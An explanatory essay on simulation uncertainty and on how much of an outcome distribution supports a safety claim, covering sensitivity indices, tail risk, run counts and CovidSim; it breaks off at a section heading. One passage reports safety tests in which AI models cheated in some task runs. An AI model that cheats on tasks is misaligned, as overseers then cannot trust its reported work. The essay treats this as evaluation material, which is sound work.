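# How much of a simulated outcome distribution to report before trusting a safety claim about a deployed AI system

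## Simulations, outcome distributions and safety claims

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individual agents follow rules and interact, and their combined behaviour produces the overall outcome. Epidemiologists use such models to study how an infection spreads through a city, and economists and disaster planners use them too. *Large Population Models* (Chopra, 2025) describes one with 8.4 million agents representing the residents of New York City, who go to work, catch COVID-19 and choose whether to isolate. An "agent" here is a simulated person, not an AI program that carries out tasks for a user, although some recent simulations use language models to make the simulated people's decisions.

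Companies and researchers also simulate online platforms and AI systems, sometimes to argue that a system is safe enough to release. Such a simulation produces many possible outcomes, but the people who publish it often report a single average or rate. How much of the full set of outcomes a reader needs to see before trusting the safety claim depends on what the claim is and why the outcomes differ.

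### An imagined video platform

Suppose a video platform has 10,000 users and 1,000 videos, 20 of which break the platform's rules against harmful content. Each simulated user opens the app a few times a day. A ranking rule then gives every video a score, and the user sees the ten videos with the highest scores:

score = match with the user's interests + b × log(1 + views so far)

The number b sets how much popularity counts. The user watches each of the ten videos with some probability, and each view raises that video's score for everybody else. Then the next user opens the app. After 90 simulated days, the program computes the outcome, harmful exposure, which is the number of views per 10,000 that went to any of the 20 harmful videos.

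That number emerges as the simulation runs and is not set in the program. If a harmful video happens to get a few hundred views early on, the popularity term moves it into more people's top ten, where it gets even more views. In most runs, the harmful videos stay obscure.

Real platforms track a very similar quantity. YouTube measures its Violative View Rate, the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company samples views, and reviewers judge which of the sampled videos break the rules. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* reported a rate of 16 to 18 per 10,000 views for the last quarter of 2020.

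To learn about a real platform from a simulated one, researchers first have to calibrate the simulation by choosing inputs that make its output match observed data. Suppose the real platform's logs show that people watch an average of 12 videos a day. The simulation would match that average if its users opened the app four times a day and watched three videos each time, or if they opened it twice and watched six. But these two settings could produce different amounts of harmful exposure, because people who open the app more often see a freshly updated ranking more often.

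This is a general difficulty. Agent-based models involve chance and modellers can observe only part of what they simulate, so, as Chopra points out, several sets of parameter values may fit the same data. One response is to keep all the plausible values and weight them, using Bayes' theorem:

π(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ) × π(θ)

Here θ is the set of parameters and y is the observed data. The term π(θ) is how plausible the modeller thought each value of θ was before seeing the data, and p(y | θ) is how probable the data would be if that value were correct. Modellers can't calculate p(y | θ) directly for most agent-based models, so they use methods that don't need it, such as running the simulation at many values of θ and keeping those whose output is close to the data.

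One run of a calibrated model still gives only one outcome. The program uses random numbers to decide, for example, whether a given user watches a given video, and it generates them with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. As the overview *Agent-Based Modelling* (2020) explains, results are reproducible because reusing a seed repeats the run, while changing it gives a new one. With different seeds, the outputs vary even when every parameter and starting condition stays the same, as *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) notes for biological models. Many runs together give an outcome distribution, which shows the outcomes the simulation produces and how often each occurs.

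### Four sources of spread

The seed is only one reason why outcomes differ. It helps to write the outcome as a function of four arguments:

q(θ, M, S, ω)

θ is the set of inputs, M the model (its rules, and the way it measures the outcome), S the scenario and ω the random seed. Varying one argument while holding the other three fixed isolates one source of spread.

Changing ω alone gives run-to-run variation, which on the video platform comes from which videos happen to catch on in the first week. This variation tends to matter more for smaller groups. In *Uncertainty assessment of spatial dynamic microsimulations*, Dumont, Alsaloum and colleagues (2025) varied the employment part of MikroSim, a simulation of the German population. Run-to-run variation was negligible for a whole federal state. In single districts, it was the main source of variation in outputs that employment affects only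 indirectly, and it also mattered for employment outputs in small subgroups. Twenty harmful videos among a thousand are also a small group, so exposure to them could vary widely between runs while total viewing hardly changes.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the value of θ. Nobody knows the exact probability that a user watches a video on the screen, so the modeller draws it from the range that calibration has not ruled out. Better data can narrow that range.

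Structural uncertainty is doubt about M itself. People may send videos to their friends, which the imagined platform leaves out, or the real ranking rule may reward minutes watched instead of views. The choice of measure is also a structural uncertainty. YouTube prefers counting views to timing removals, and gives the example of a video that stays up for more than a day but draws 100 views, and another that reaches thousands of people within hours before moderators remove it. The first video is the worse failure by time to removal, but the second is worse by views. Even after a measure is chosen, a change in its definition can change the result without any change in what people watch. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports that the Violative View Rate rose slightly in early 2025 because YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling.

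A scenario, S, is a fixed set of outside conditions, such as an election campaign, a mostly teenage user base or a legal ban on autoplay. Scenarios often have no sensible probability, so modellers run each one separately. In the German study, one scenario assumed that migration would continue at its 2011 to 2021 average, and the other left out the refugee arrivals of 2015 and 2016 and the pandemic year 2020. Deciding which is the better guide to 2040 is a matter of judgement.

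*Quantifying Uncertainty in Infectious Disease Mechanistic Models* (2021) divides uncertainty slightly differently, into data, stochastic and structural uncertainty. These categories are also partly a matter of convention. Dumont and colleagues list the choice of survey years under parameter uncertainty when they set up their experiment, but count it among the modelling decisions in their conclusions. A "95 percent interval" is therefore not much use until the reader knows which of the four arguments the modeller varied to get it.

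The same study shows how far off an interval can be when the modeller varies too little. For its full-population model, decisions such as whether to adjust the projections to local data had more influence than the randomness inside the simulation, which most analysts concentrate on. The study covers one module of one country's model, and a very large survey had made the estimated coefficients unusually precise, so the ranking of causes may well differ elsewhere. But the finding that more runs do not reduce structural uncertainty hardly depends on the German data, because repeating q with M fixed, even a million times, shows nothing about what another M would have given.

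### Twenty invented outcomes

Now suppose the modeller runs the video platform twenty times, drawing a new θ and a new ω each time and leaving M and S alone. The company has said that it would regard anything above 40 harmful views per 10,000 as unacceptable. In ascending order, the outcomes are:

6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13, 13, 14, 15, 16, 70, 95

The 20 results add up to 360, so the mean is 18. That is less than half the limit, and it equals the upper end of what YouTube reported for late 2020. Somebody who saw only the mean would probably be reassured, but no run came out at 18. The nearest result is 16, and the next one up is 70.

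A quantile is the value that a given share of the outcomes does not exceed. The 50 percent quantile, or median, is 11. The 90 percent quantile is 16, because eighteen of the twenty outcomes are 16 or lower, and the 95 percent quantile is 70. A company that published the 90 percent quantile would be reporting a number below the mean, but if it published the 95 percent quantile, it would have to report a breach of its own limit.

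The tail is the rare, extreme end of the distribution, in this case the runs at 70 and 95. These two runs contribute 165 of the 360 points that go into the mean. The exceedance probability is the probability that an outcome is worse than a stated threshold. For a threshold of 40 it is 2 in 20, or 10 percent, and for a threshold of 80 it is 5 percent. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of this probability. If the true probability of exceeding 40 is 10 percent, about one in eight batches of twenty runs will contain no run worse than 40.

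Each entry in the list is a rate computed over all the views in one run, and the distribution describes how that rate differs between runs. A developer who simulates one deployment and publishes its rate has therefore published a single entry from such a list, however many views or conversations went into it. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* describes averaging over repeated runs as a way to keep random variation from confusing the results. This is sensible for someone studying a model's typical behaviour, but it hides the variation between runs that matters to someone worried about the run at 95.

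The meaning of the 10 percent also depends on what caused the two bad runs. If both had an unusual θ, with users who click on nearly anything, there is a 10 percent chance that the real platform has such users and that almost every quarter will be bad. A good measurement of user behaviour would show whether it does. If the bad runs instead differ from the others only in ω, measuring the users will not help. The platform faces a new 10 percent risk each quarter, and the chance of at least one bad quarter in ten is about 65 percent. Analysts separate such causes with sensitivity indices, which give the share of an output's variance due to each input or combination of inputs.

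### Comparative, rate and bound claims

Simulations of AI deployments often have no interacting population. The method in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write another, and counts how often the new replies misbehave. The four arguments still apply. The scenario, S, is the mix of past conversations. M includes the decision to simulate one reply instead of a whole exchange, and the instructions another AI model uses to grade that reply. OpenAI names two main sources of error, an unrealistic replay environment and a shift in what users ask. The first is an error in M and the second is an error in S, so running more seeds would not correct either.

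A comparative claim is a claim that one system misbehaves less than another. For example, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security company, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs on ordinary tasks and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Such a claim can be true even if the measured rates are far off. If the tests provoke three times as much cheating as real work does for both systems, the order stays the same.

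The reader needs to know which part of each distribution the comparison uses. Imagine a second ranking rule for the video platform whose twenty outcomes all lie between 13 and 17, with a mean and median of 15. It beats the first rule on the mean, 15 against 18, and by a wide margin on the worst run, but loses on the median, 15 against 11. Either company could truthfully call its own rule the safer one. Gray Swan's percentages are means over 25 test situations. A mean of 8 percent could come from an agent that cheats in 8 percent of runs in every situation or from one that always cheats in two situations and never in the other 23, and these two agents call for different precautions.

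A rate claim states about how often a given failure occurs in use, for example that a model will deceive users about its tools in 10 of every 100,000 replies. OpenAI distinguishes this from predicting only whether a failure will become more or less common, and treats getting the rate right as the harder standard. The threefold exaggeration that leaves a comparison intact would make a rate claim wrong. The reader needs the centre of the distribution, an interval around it, and some record of how earlier forecasts turned out. OpenAI's forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.67 in 100,000. About half the forecasts missed by at least that much, and someone deciding on a release would want to know how large those errors were.

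A bound claim states that a failure is rarer, or an outcome less severe, than a given level. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's article, registered one in advance, predicting that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of roughly 3 in 100,000 or higher.

For a bound claim, the centre of the distribution is nearly irrelevant. If engineers reduced the eighteen ordinary outcomes on the video platform to zero, the mean would fall from 18 to 8.25, but the probability of exceeding 40 would still be 10 percent. The evidence has to come from the tail, where it is scarcest. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so a developer who wants to promise a rate of one in a million needs other evidence, such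 as tests where people deliberately try to provoke the failure. Williams and colleagues describe their 0.003 percent as a threshold of detectable incidence, which reflects what their audit could find rather than what users could tolerate. On a service that sends a hundred million replies a day, a failure just under that threshold would occur almost 3,000 times a day.

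## Passing uncertainty through a simulation and finding its causes

Each of the twenty invented runs of the video platform drew a new θ and a new ω, so the modeller cannot tell from the list alone whether unusual users or unlucky seeds produced the results of 70 and 95. To find out, the modeller has to plan the runs so that they separate the two causes.

### Input distributions, settings and seeds

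Monte Carlo propagation begins with a probability distribution for each uncertain input. In *A methodology for performing global uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in systems biology*, Marino, Hogue and colleagues (2008) recommend a uniform distribution over a wide range for inputs that nobody has measured, and a wide normal distribution where biologists know which values are more common. When a range spans several orders of magnitude, they suggest sampling on a log scale, because otherwise few draws would land on the smallest values. Fitting the inputs to data, as researchers did for a simulation of content moderation on Twitter, can narrow these distributions.

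The program then draws a value for every input, runs the model, records the outcome and repeats. Purely random draws tend to cluster in some places and leave gaps in others, and Latin hypercube sampling is a way to avoid the gaps. Suppose the chance that a user watches a video is uniformly distributed between 0.1 and 0.6, and the popularity weight b is uniformly distributed between 0 and 5. For five runs, the method divides each range into five equally probable intervals, draws one value from each interval, and randomly pairs the values of b with the watching probabilities. According to Marino and colleagues, this takes fewer runs than random sampling to estimate the average output equally accurately. But it guarantees even coverage only for each input separately. The five runs cover just five of the 25 possible pairs of intervals, and a bad outcome may occur only in one of the other 20.

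A setting is one combination of input values, and the modeller runs each setting with several seeds. The number of seeds needed depends on what the modeller measures and when. In a simulation of tuberculosis bacteria and immune cells in a small patch of lung, Marino and colleagues ran one setting ten times. The standard deviation of the bacterial count was 62.4 percent of its mean on day 30 of the simulated infection, but only 3.5 percent on day 500.

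*Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (Hamis, Stratiev and Powathil, 2019) describes a procedure for choosing the number of runs, called consistency analysis. The modeller makes 20 groups of n runs at the same setting and compares the groups. The score for a comparison is the probability that a random run from one group has a higher outcome than a random run from another, with ties counting half, so two identical groups score 0.5. The modeller raises n until the scores differ from 0.5 by no more than 0.06. This cut-off comes from conventions set by the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who warned that researchers should set their own. It is probably too loose for safety purposes. If two groups match except that 5 percent of the runs in one are worse than anything in the other, the score is 0.525, and the groups count as consistent.

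With several seeds at every setting, the modeller can divide the variance of the outcome q into two parts:

Var(q) = Var_θ(E_ω[q | θ]) + E_θ(Var_ω[q | θ])

The first part is how much the average outcome varies between settings, which is due to the parameters. The second is how much runs vary within a setting, which is due to the seeds. Suppose there are ten seeds per setting, the variance within settings averages 100, and the setting averages have a variance of 50. Averaging ten runs doesn't remove all the seed noise, so 100/10 = 10 of the 50 is due to the seeds and the other 40 to the parameters. The total variance is 40 + 100 = 140, so the parameters account for 29 percent of it.

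### Varying one input at a time

The simplest way to find out which parameters matter is to start from the calibrated values and change one input at a time, holding the rest fixed. This takes little computation and is easy to explain, but it misses effects that need two changes at once. Suppose harmful exposure is 80 when popularity counts heavily in the ranking and users click on nearly anything, and 10 otherwise. A modeller who starts from moderate values and raises only the popularity weight, then only the click rate, gets 10 both times and wrongly concludes that neither input matters.

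Morris screening repeats this exercise from many starting points. From a random setting x, the program raises one input by a step Δ and computes the elementary effect:

EE_i = [f(x with input i raised by Δ) − f(x)] / Δ

It then changes the next input, keeping the earlier changes, until it has changed all of them. One path through k inputs takes k + 1 runs, so 20 paths through ten inputs take 220 runs, before any repeats with different seeds. An input is influential if its effects are large on average, ignoring their signs. If an input's effect varies a lot between starting points, its influence is nonlinear or depends on other inputs.

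In *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models*, Rohr and Nardini (2025) criticise the method for ignoring interactions. That seems slightly harsh, since varying effects can indicate interactions, though they don't show which inputs interact. Marino and colleagues recommend the method as a first pass when a single run takes hours or days, and it is good at finding inputs that can safely stay fixed in later, more computationally demanding work.

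### Dividing the variance

Sobol indices are the standard kind of sensitivity index. For an output Y and an input X_i, the first-order index is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

To read the formula, fix X_i at some value and average Y over all the other inputs. The numerator is how much that average moves as X_i changes. The total index is

T_i = E[Var(Y | X_~i)] / Var(Y)

where X_~i means all the inputs except X_i. This time everything except X_i stays fixed, and the numerator is how much Y still varies, averaged over the values of the other inputs. The total index includes every interaction in which X_i takes part.

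In the example of popularity and clicking, suppose each input is high with probability 0.1, independently of the other. Each then has a first-order index of 0.09 and a total index of 0.91. Each input alone explains about 9% of the variance, and the remaining 82% comes from their interaction.

The usual way to estimate these indices is to draw two independent tables of N settings each. For each of the Q inputs, a further table is the first with that input's column replaced by the second's. Comparing rows that differ only in that input gives the total index, and comparing rows that share only that input gives the first-order index. The method needs N(Q + 2) settings in total. Rohr and Nardini used N = 512 for a tumour model with ten inputs, which gave 6,144 settings. Ten seeds per setting would make 61,440 runs, or about six weeks on one processor at a minute per run.

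Behavioural rules can be inputs to a sensitivity analysis, alongside numerical parameters. *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models* (Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues, 2022) does this by letting each rule take one of a few named values. It tests the method on the Garbage Can Model, a classic simulation of decisions in organisations, in which people, problems and solutions move around and sometimes meet. Varying three rules and seven parameters together gave 11,664 settings, each run with 100 seeds. The output was the share of decisions that solve a problem. The most important input was the rule that decides whether minor problems can come up when important choices are being made. An analysis of parameters alone would have held that rule fixed and missed its effect. Varying rules is one way to bring structural uncertainty into the calculation, although it only covers alternatives that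 somebody has thought of and programmed.

Reading the indices as shares of variance also requires the inputs to be independent, and calibration often makes them dependent. For instance, a setting with more visits must have fewer videos per visit to match the video platform's logs. Shapley effects are an alternative for dependent inputs. An input's Shapley effect is the extra share of variance explained when it is added to the analysis, averaged over every possible order of adding the inputs. As Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) explain in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, the effects are never negative and sum to one, but an input that has no effect on the output can get a positive share because it is correlated with one that does.

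Some inputs exist only in some runs. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues, 2026) studies a farm simulation in which the dose of a second fertilisation is defined only if the farmer fertilises at least twice. Filling in a default dose for the other runs biases the classical indices and can hide the influence of the earlier decision, so the paper introduces an analysis that follows the tree of decisions. A simulation of a video platform would have the same problem with the length of an autoplay countdown, which matters only if autoplay is on.

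### Cheaper substitutes for the simulation

A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slow simulation. The modeller runs the simulation at a few hundred settings, fits a statistical model to the results, and uses that model to predict the outcome at the many thousands of settings a Sobol analysis needs. The statistical model may be a polynomial, a neural network or a Gaussian process, which also estimates its own error. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* describes how researchers used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to compare vaccination and lockdown policies faster in a COVID-19 model of Chicago.

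Using a surrogate saves computation but creates risks that matter for safety claims. Many statistical surrogates assume that the output changes smoothly, according to the same review, and may fail where a simulation has tipping points. Sensitivity indices computed from a surrogate describe the surrogate, and how well they reflect the original model is largely an open question, according to *Efficient Computation of Sobol' Indices for Stochastic Models* (Hart, Alexanderian and Gremaud, 2016). The surrogate in that paper adds up separate curves for each input, so it cannot represent an interaction such as the one between popularity and clicking. A surrogate also cannot learn about an event that is absent from its training runs.

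### How random seeds distort the indices

The formulas for Sobol indices assume that the same inputs always give the same output, which is false for an agent-based model. The estimate of a total index compares pairs of runs that differ in one input. If the two runs also have different seeds, the calculation counts the resulting noise as an effect of that input. An input with no effect would then get a total index equal to the noise's share of the variance.

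Marino and colleagues measured the problem with a dummy, an input that appears nowhere in the model, so its index should be zero. They used the extended Fourier amplitude sensitivity test (eFAST), which varies each input at its own frequency over a long series of runs. The variance of the output at an input's frequency gives that input's first-order index. For the total index, eFAST subtracts the variance at the other inputs' frequencies and assigns the rest to that input. Random noise has no particular frequency, so much of it ends up in that remainder.

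In the tuberculosis model, the dummy input received a total index of 24.3 percent. Marino and colleagues concluded that total indices of roughly 20 to 30 percent for real inputs were probably artefacts as well. Averaging four seeds per setting cut the dummy's index by more than half, while the first-order indices were hardly affected with or without averaging. Simplifying assumptions in the method also raised the dummy's index, which was about 11 percent in a predator-prey model with no randomness. Including a dummy is an easy precaution that shows readers how large an index can be for an input that has no effect.

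The eFAST analysis took 53,456 runs. Latin hypercube sampling with partial rank correlation found a similar set of important inputs in 300 runs. Partial rank correlation measures how steadily the output rises or falls with one input after removing the linear effects of the others, so it can miss an input whose effect changes direction. For the same 300 runs, the method did better with 100 settings and three seeds each than with 300 settings and one seed each, because averaging the three seeds removed some noise.

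Averaging over seeds has a cost of its own, which Hart and colleagues show with a model of one line:

Y = μ + σW

Here W is random noise with mean zero, μ is an input between 0 and 1, and σ is an input that sets the size of the noise. If the modeller first averages Y over the noise, only μ remains. The first-order index of μ is then 1 and that of σ is 0, however widely σ varies. Hart and colleagues compute the indices separately for each value of the noise and then average them. When σ varies between 1 and 11, its average index under their formula is 0.88.

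The popularity weight on the video platform could easily behave like σ, making the results more variable without changing the average much. Marino and colleagues say that averaging is reliable only if the outcomes cluster around one central value, so the average would be misleading at a setting where one seed in ten ends in disaster.

### An input that matters mainly in the tail

Even perfectly estimated Sobol indices can point to the wrong input if the question is about extreme outcomes. Consider a model with three independent inputs:

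Y = 3A + 2B + 10C

A and B are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. C equals 1 with probability 0.01 and is otherwise 0. On the video platform, A and B might represent ordinary differences in taste and activity, and C might represent a coordinated campaign to push a harmful video. Outcomes above 12 are unacceptable.

A contributes 3² = 9 to the variance, B contributes 2² = 4, and C contributes 10² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99, for a total of 13.99. A therefore accounts for 64 percent of the variance, B for 29 percent and C for 7 percent. A modeller who followed this ranking would study A first and might well fix C at zero to save simulation runs.

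Now take the outcomes above 12. The sum 3A + 2B has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of √13, or about 3.61. If C is 0, that sum has to exceed 12, which is 3.33 standard deviations above its mean and has a probability of 0.000437. If C is 1, the sum only has to exceed 2, and the probability of that is 0.2896. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

P(Y > 12) = 0.99 × 0.000437 + 0.01 × 0.2896 = 0.000433 + 0.002896 = 0.00333

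Y exceeds 12 about once in 300 runs, and C equals 1 in 87 percent of those runs. If the platform could rule out the campaigns that C represents, the variance would fall by only 7 percent, but the probability of Y exceeding 12 would drop to about 1 in 2,300. Learning that A is exactly 0 would remove 64 percent of the variance but lower that probability only to 1 in 630.

The tail also depends heavily on the assumed probability of a campaign, which is hard to check. If the true probability is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the variance of Y rises by 7 percent, while the probability that Y exceeds 12 nearly doubles, to 0.62 percent.

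To find inputs like C, analysts replace Y with an indicator that equals 1 if Y is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, then compute sensitivity indices for the indicator. Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, call this target sensitivity analysis. They also describe conditional sensitivity analysis, which uses only the runs past the threshold to find what makes them more or less extreme. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) gives the example of a river, where the inputs that change the water level from day to day need not be the ones that determine whether it floods.

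For the indicator, the first-order index becomes

S_i = Var(P(Y > t | X_i)) / [p(1 − p)]

where t is the threshold and p is the exceedance probability. Applying this formula and the matching one for the total index, both of which Monteiro and colleagues set out, to the three inputs gives:

| Input | Share of the variance of Y | First-order index for Y > 12 | Total index for Y > 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
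| A | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.29 | less than 0.01 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

C moves from last place to first. Its first-order index is only 0.25 because a campaign alone usually isn't enough to push Y above 12. Y stays at or below 12 in 71 percent of the runs with C = 1. The total indices add up to more than 1 because each interaction counts towards every input involved. Y is a plain sum, so the interactions come entirely from asking whether it exceeds 12. A report that gives only first-order indices for a rare failure will therefore leave most of it unexplained.

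An older method, which Raguet and Marrel trace to Spear and Hornberger in 1980, compares each input's values in the bad runs with its values in the rest. C equals 1 in 87 percent of the bad runs and in 0.7 percent of the others. The method needs no special sampling plan, so a modeller can apply it to existing runs, but the comparison is of little use with only a handful of bad runs.

### How many runs are enough

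The number of runs needed to bound a quantile does not depend on the shape of the distribution. Suppose a developer wants to state, with 95 percent confidence, a value that at least 95 percent of outcomes stay below. The developer can run the simulation 59 times independently and report the highest outcome. That value is too low only if every run lands below the 95 percent quantile. Each run has a 95 percent chance of doing so, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485. With 58 runs the chance is 0.0510, which exceeds the 5 percent allowed.

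The same reasoning gives 299 runs for the 99 percent quantile and 2,995 for the 99.9 percent quantile, again with 95 percent confidence. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) gives Wilks's general formula from 1941, which also covers limits based on the second-highest or a lower outcome. With 93 runs, for example, the second-highest outcome can serve as the upper limit for the 95 percent quantile. The formula assumes independent draws, which Latin hypercube sampling does not provide.

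Nuclear engineers often use the 59-run limit, with mixed results. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found that the limit tends to lie well above the true 95 percent quantile. This is expected because the highest of 59 outcomes falls on average at about the 98 percent quantile.

The limit is also unstable from one batch of runs to the next. In an example from *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013), 234 of 1,000 further batches of 59 runs had a higher maximum than the first batch. On average, a new batch exceeds an earlier one half the time, so the first batch's maximum was higher than most. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* points out that a simulation with more than one output to keep within limits needs a different version of the formula.

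A larger problem for safety claims is that the limit can leave out the most extreme outcomes. The 95 percent quantile of 3A + 2B + 10C is about 6.2, and 59 runs have a 55 percent chance of never producing C = 1. A developer could therefore report a correct 95/95 limit without having seen C = 1, the event that causes most of the outcomes above 12.

Estimating the probability of a rare outcome directly takes far more runs. Monteiro and colleagues give the rule that estimating a probability of about 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10 percent takes 10ʳ⁺² runs. For the 1 in 300 chance of exceeding 12, that is about 30,000 runs, which is why people try to extrapolate from less extreme results.

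Modellers often choose a round number of runs in advance. Statistical model checking, when used to estimate quantities, instead fixes the precision in advance and repeats the simulation until the estimate reaches it. Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model*, applied it to a simulated economy in which firms innovate, borrow, hire and forecast demand. They varied 12 parameters one at a time and tracked unemployment, growth and the market share of one firm. For each parameter value, their software added runs until the 95 percent confidence interval around the mean was narrow enough. For unemployment, which was about 4.7 percent in the reference case, that meant no more than half a percentage point either side of the mean.

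Reaching the set precision took between about 1,450 and 14,000 runs on average, depending on the parameter and the output. Exploratory studies often use only 50 or 100. The width of a confidence interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so an interval from 100 runs would be roughly four to twelve times as wide. Fixing the precision made the parameters easier to compare. Changes in credit requirements clearly shifted unemployment, while the parameters governing how firms switch between forecasting rules had almost no effect.

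This is good practice that AI developers could copy, although the study has some limits as a model for safety work. It estimates means rather than tails, and its base parameter values come from an earlier study rather than a fit to economic data. Each experiment varies only one parameter, so the forecasting parameters may still matter in combination, as Blando and colleagues acknowledge.

### Finding the conditions that produce bad outcomes

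After finding that C matters, a tester still needs to find which input values lead to bad outcomes. Raguet and Marrel treat these as separate tasks, and scenario discovery is a method for the second. The modeller runs the simulation over a wide range of inputs and labels each run as acceptable or bad. An algorithm then searches for a region, defined by limits on a few inputs, that contains many bad runs and few acceptable ones. A common algorithm starts with the full range of every input and repeatedly cuts the thin slice whose removal most raises the share of bad runs in what remains.

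A region's coverage is the share of all bad runs that fall inside it, and its density is the share of runs inside it that are bad. In the example with three inputs, the region C = 1 has a coverage of 87 percent and a density of 29 percent. Adding the condition that A is above 0 raises the density to 54 percent and lowers the coverage only to 81 percent. This gives people a description they can act on, such as "a coordinated campaign at a time when users are more receptive than average". The remaining 19 percent of bad runs lie outside the region, so not everything outside it is safe.

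Rohr and Nardini's method is similar but doesn't use a threshold. They summarised each run of their tumour model as a list of numbers, such as the hourly counts of four kinds of cell, and used an algorithm to group runs with similar results. Four typical patterns emerged, and they could then look up which input values led to each. To test whether the inputs determined the pattern, they formed the groups using five of the ten seeds at each setting and checked whether the other five landed in the same group. A low score on this test would mean that chance often decides the pattern, so no region of inputs would separate good runs from bad. Grouping by similarity is less suited to rare failures, though, because a few disastrous runs may end up in the nearest large group.

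Scenario discovery does not require the modeller to believe in the input distributions. The runs can cover the input ranges evenly, because the aim is to find which inputs lead to bad outcomes, not how often those outcomes occur. This makes the method useful for scenarios that have no sensible probability. It also means that the density of a region, the share of its runs that are bad, is not a forecast. If half the runs in a region are bad, the real platform faces a 50 percent risk only if it enters that region and the simulated runs there are distributed as real conditions would be.

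## CovidSim: one forecast of deaths and the distribution behind it

CovidSim is an agent-based model of an epidemic spreading through a whole country. Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London adapted it from a model for planning against pandemic influenza. It uses census data to place simulated people in households, schools and workplaces. They can infect each other there or through chance contacts in the community. In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) ran it for the United Kingdom with about 70 million simulated people.

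### What Report 9 presented

The Imperial group published its main results on 16 March 2020 in *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). The group estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody did anything to slow the virus. Slowing the epidemic without stopping it would still lead to about 250,000 deaths, and peak demand for intensive-care beds would be at least eight times the supply. The group concluded that the only viable strategy was suppression, which means making case numbers fall and keeping them low.

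Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) write in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* that CovidSim played an important role in moving British policy from herd immunity to suppression. The government also had other models. Ferguson (2023) told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* that the official modelling committee always asked at least two academic groups for comparable work, and nearly always three or more.

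The suppression policy in Report 9 combined four measures. Home isolation of sick people and quarantine of their households stayed in force throughout. The other two, social distancing for everyone and the closure of schools and universities, began when weekly new intensive-care cases rose above an "on" trigger and stopped when they fell below an "off" trigger. A table listed the deaths over two years for five "on" triggers and four values of R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. With an R0 of 2.4, an "on" trigger of 60 cases and an "off" trigger of 15, the table listed 8,700 deaths.

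Each cell of the table held one number without a range. Across the cells for all four measures, deaths ran from 5,600 to 48,000, so readers could see that the result depended heavily on R0 and the triggers. In the notation q(θ, M, S, ω), these cells differ in S, the scenario. Ferguson and colleagues also warned of "very large uncertainties" about transmission and about how people would behave. But the table didn't show how far 8,700 would move if the other inputs, θ, were somewhat wrong.

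### Varying 19 of 940 inputs

Edeling and colleagues set out to measure this. They counted 940 inputs, many of which played no part in simulating COVID-19 at that stage, such as the vaccination settings. With advice from the Imperial team, they examined 60 inputs in exploratory rounds and kept 19 for the final study. Each of the 19 had a uniform distribution over a range that came from data or expert opinion. For example:

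| Input | Value in Report 9's files | Range in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Latent period (infected but not yet infectious), days | 4.59 | 3 to 6 |
| Community contacts that remain under social distancing | 25% | 15% to 35% |
| Delay before a sick person isolates, days | 1 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| Households that comply with quarantine | 50% | 50% to 90% |

Trying three values of each input in every combination would take 3¹⁹ runs, more than a billion. Dimension-adaptive sampling needs fewer runs because it concentrates on the inputs that matter. It starts with one value for every input. The program then tries extra values of each input, runs CovidSim with them, and compares the results with the predictions of a polynomial fitted to the earlier runs. It keeps the extra values where the polynomial was furthest off, then refits the polynomial. It repeats this many times, and also tries combinations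 of inputs that it has already given extra values. An input that hardly affects deaths stays at its starting value. This reduced the number of runs to 3,000 per scenario.

The method chooses its points deliberately, so the share of the 3,000 runs with more than, say, 40,000 deaths does not estimate the probability of that outcome, and Wilks's 59-run rule does not apply. The probabilities have to come from the polynomial, a surrogate model that is probably least accurate for extreme outcomes.

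The study held the random seeds fixed. A separate test of 81 runs that varied only the seeds produced a much narrower spread than varying the inputs did. Rice and colleagues similarly found that total deaths varied by about 5 percent between runs and the date of the peak by about five days. Leaving out run-to-run variation therefore did little harm to the forecast of national deaths. It would have mattered for local forecasts, because the date of an outbreak in a particular town was uncertain by months.

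### The distribution behind 8,700

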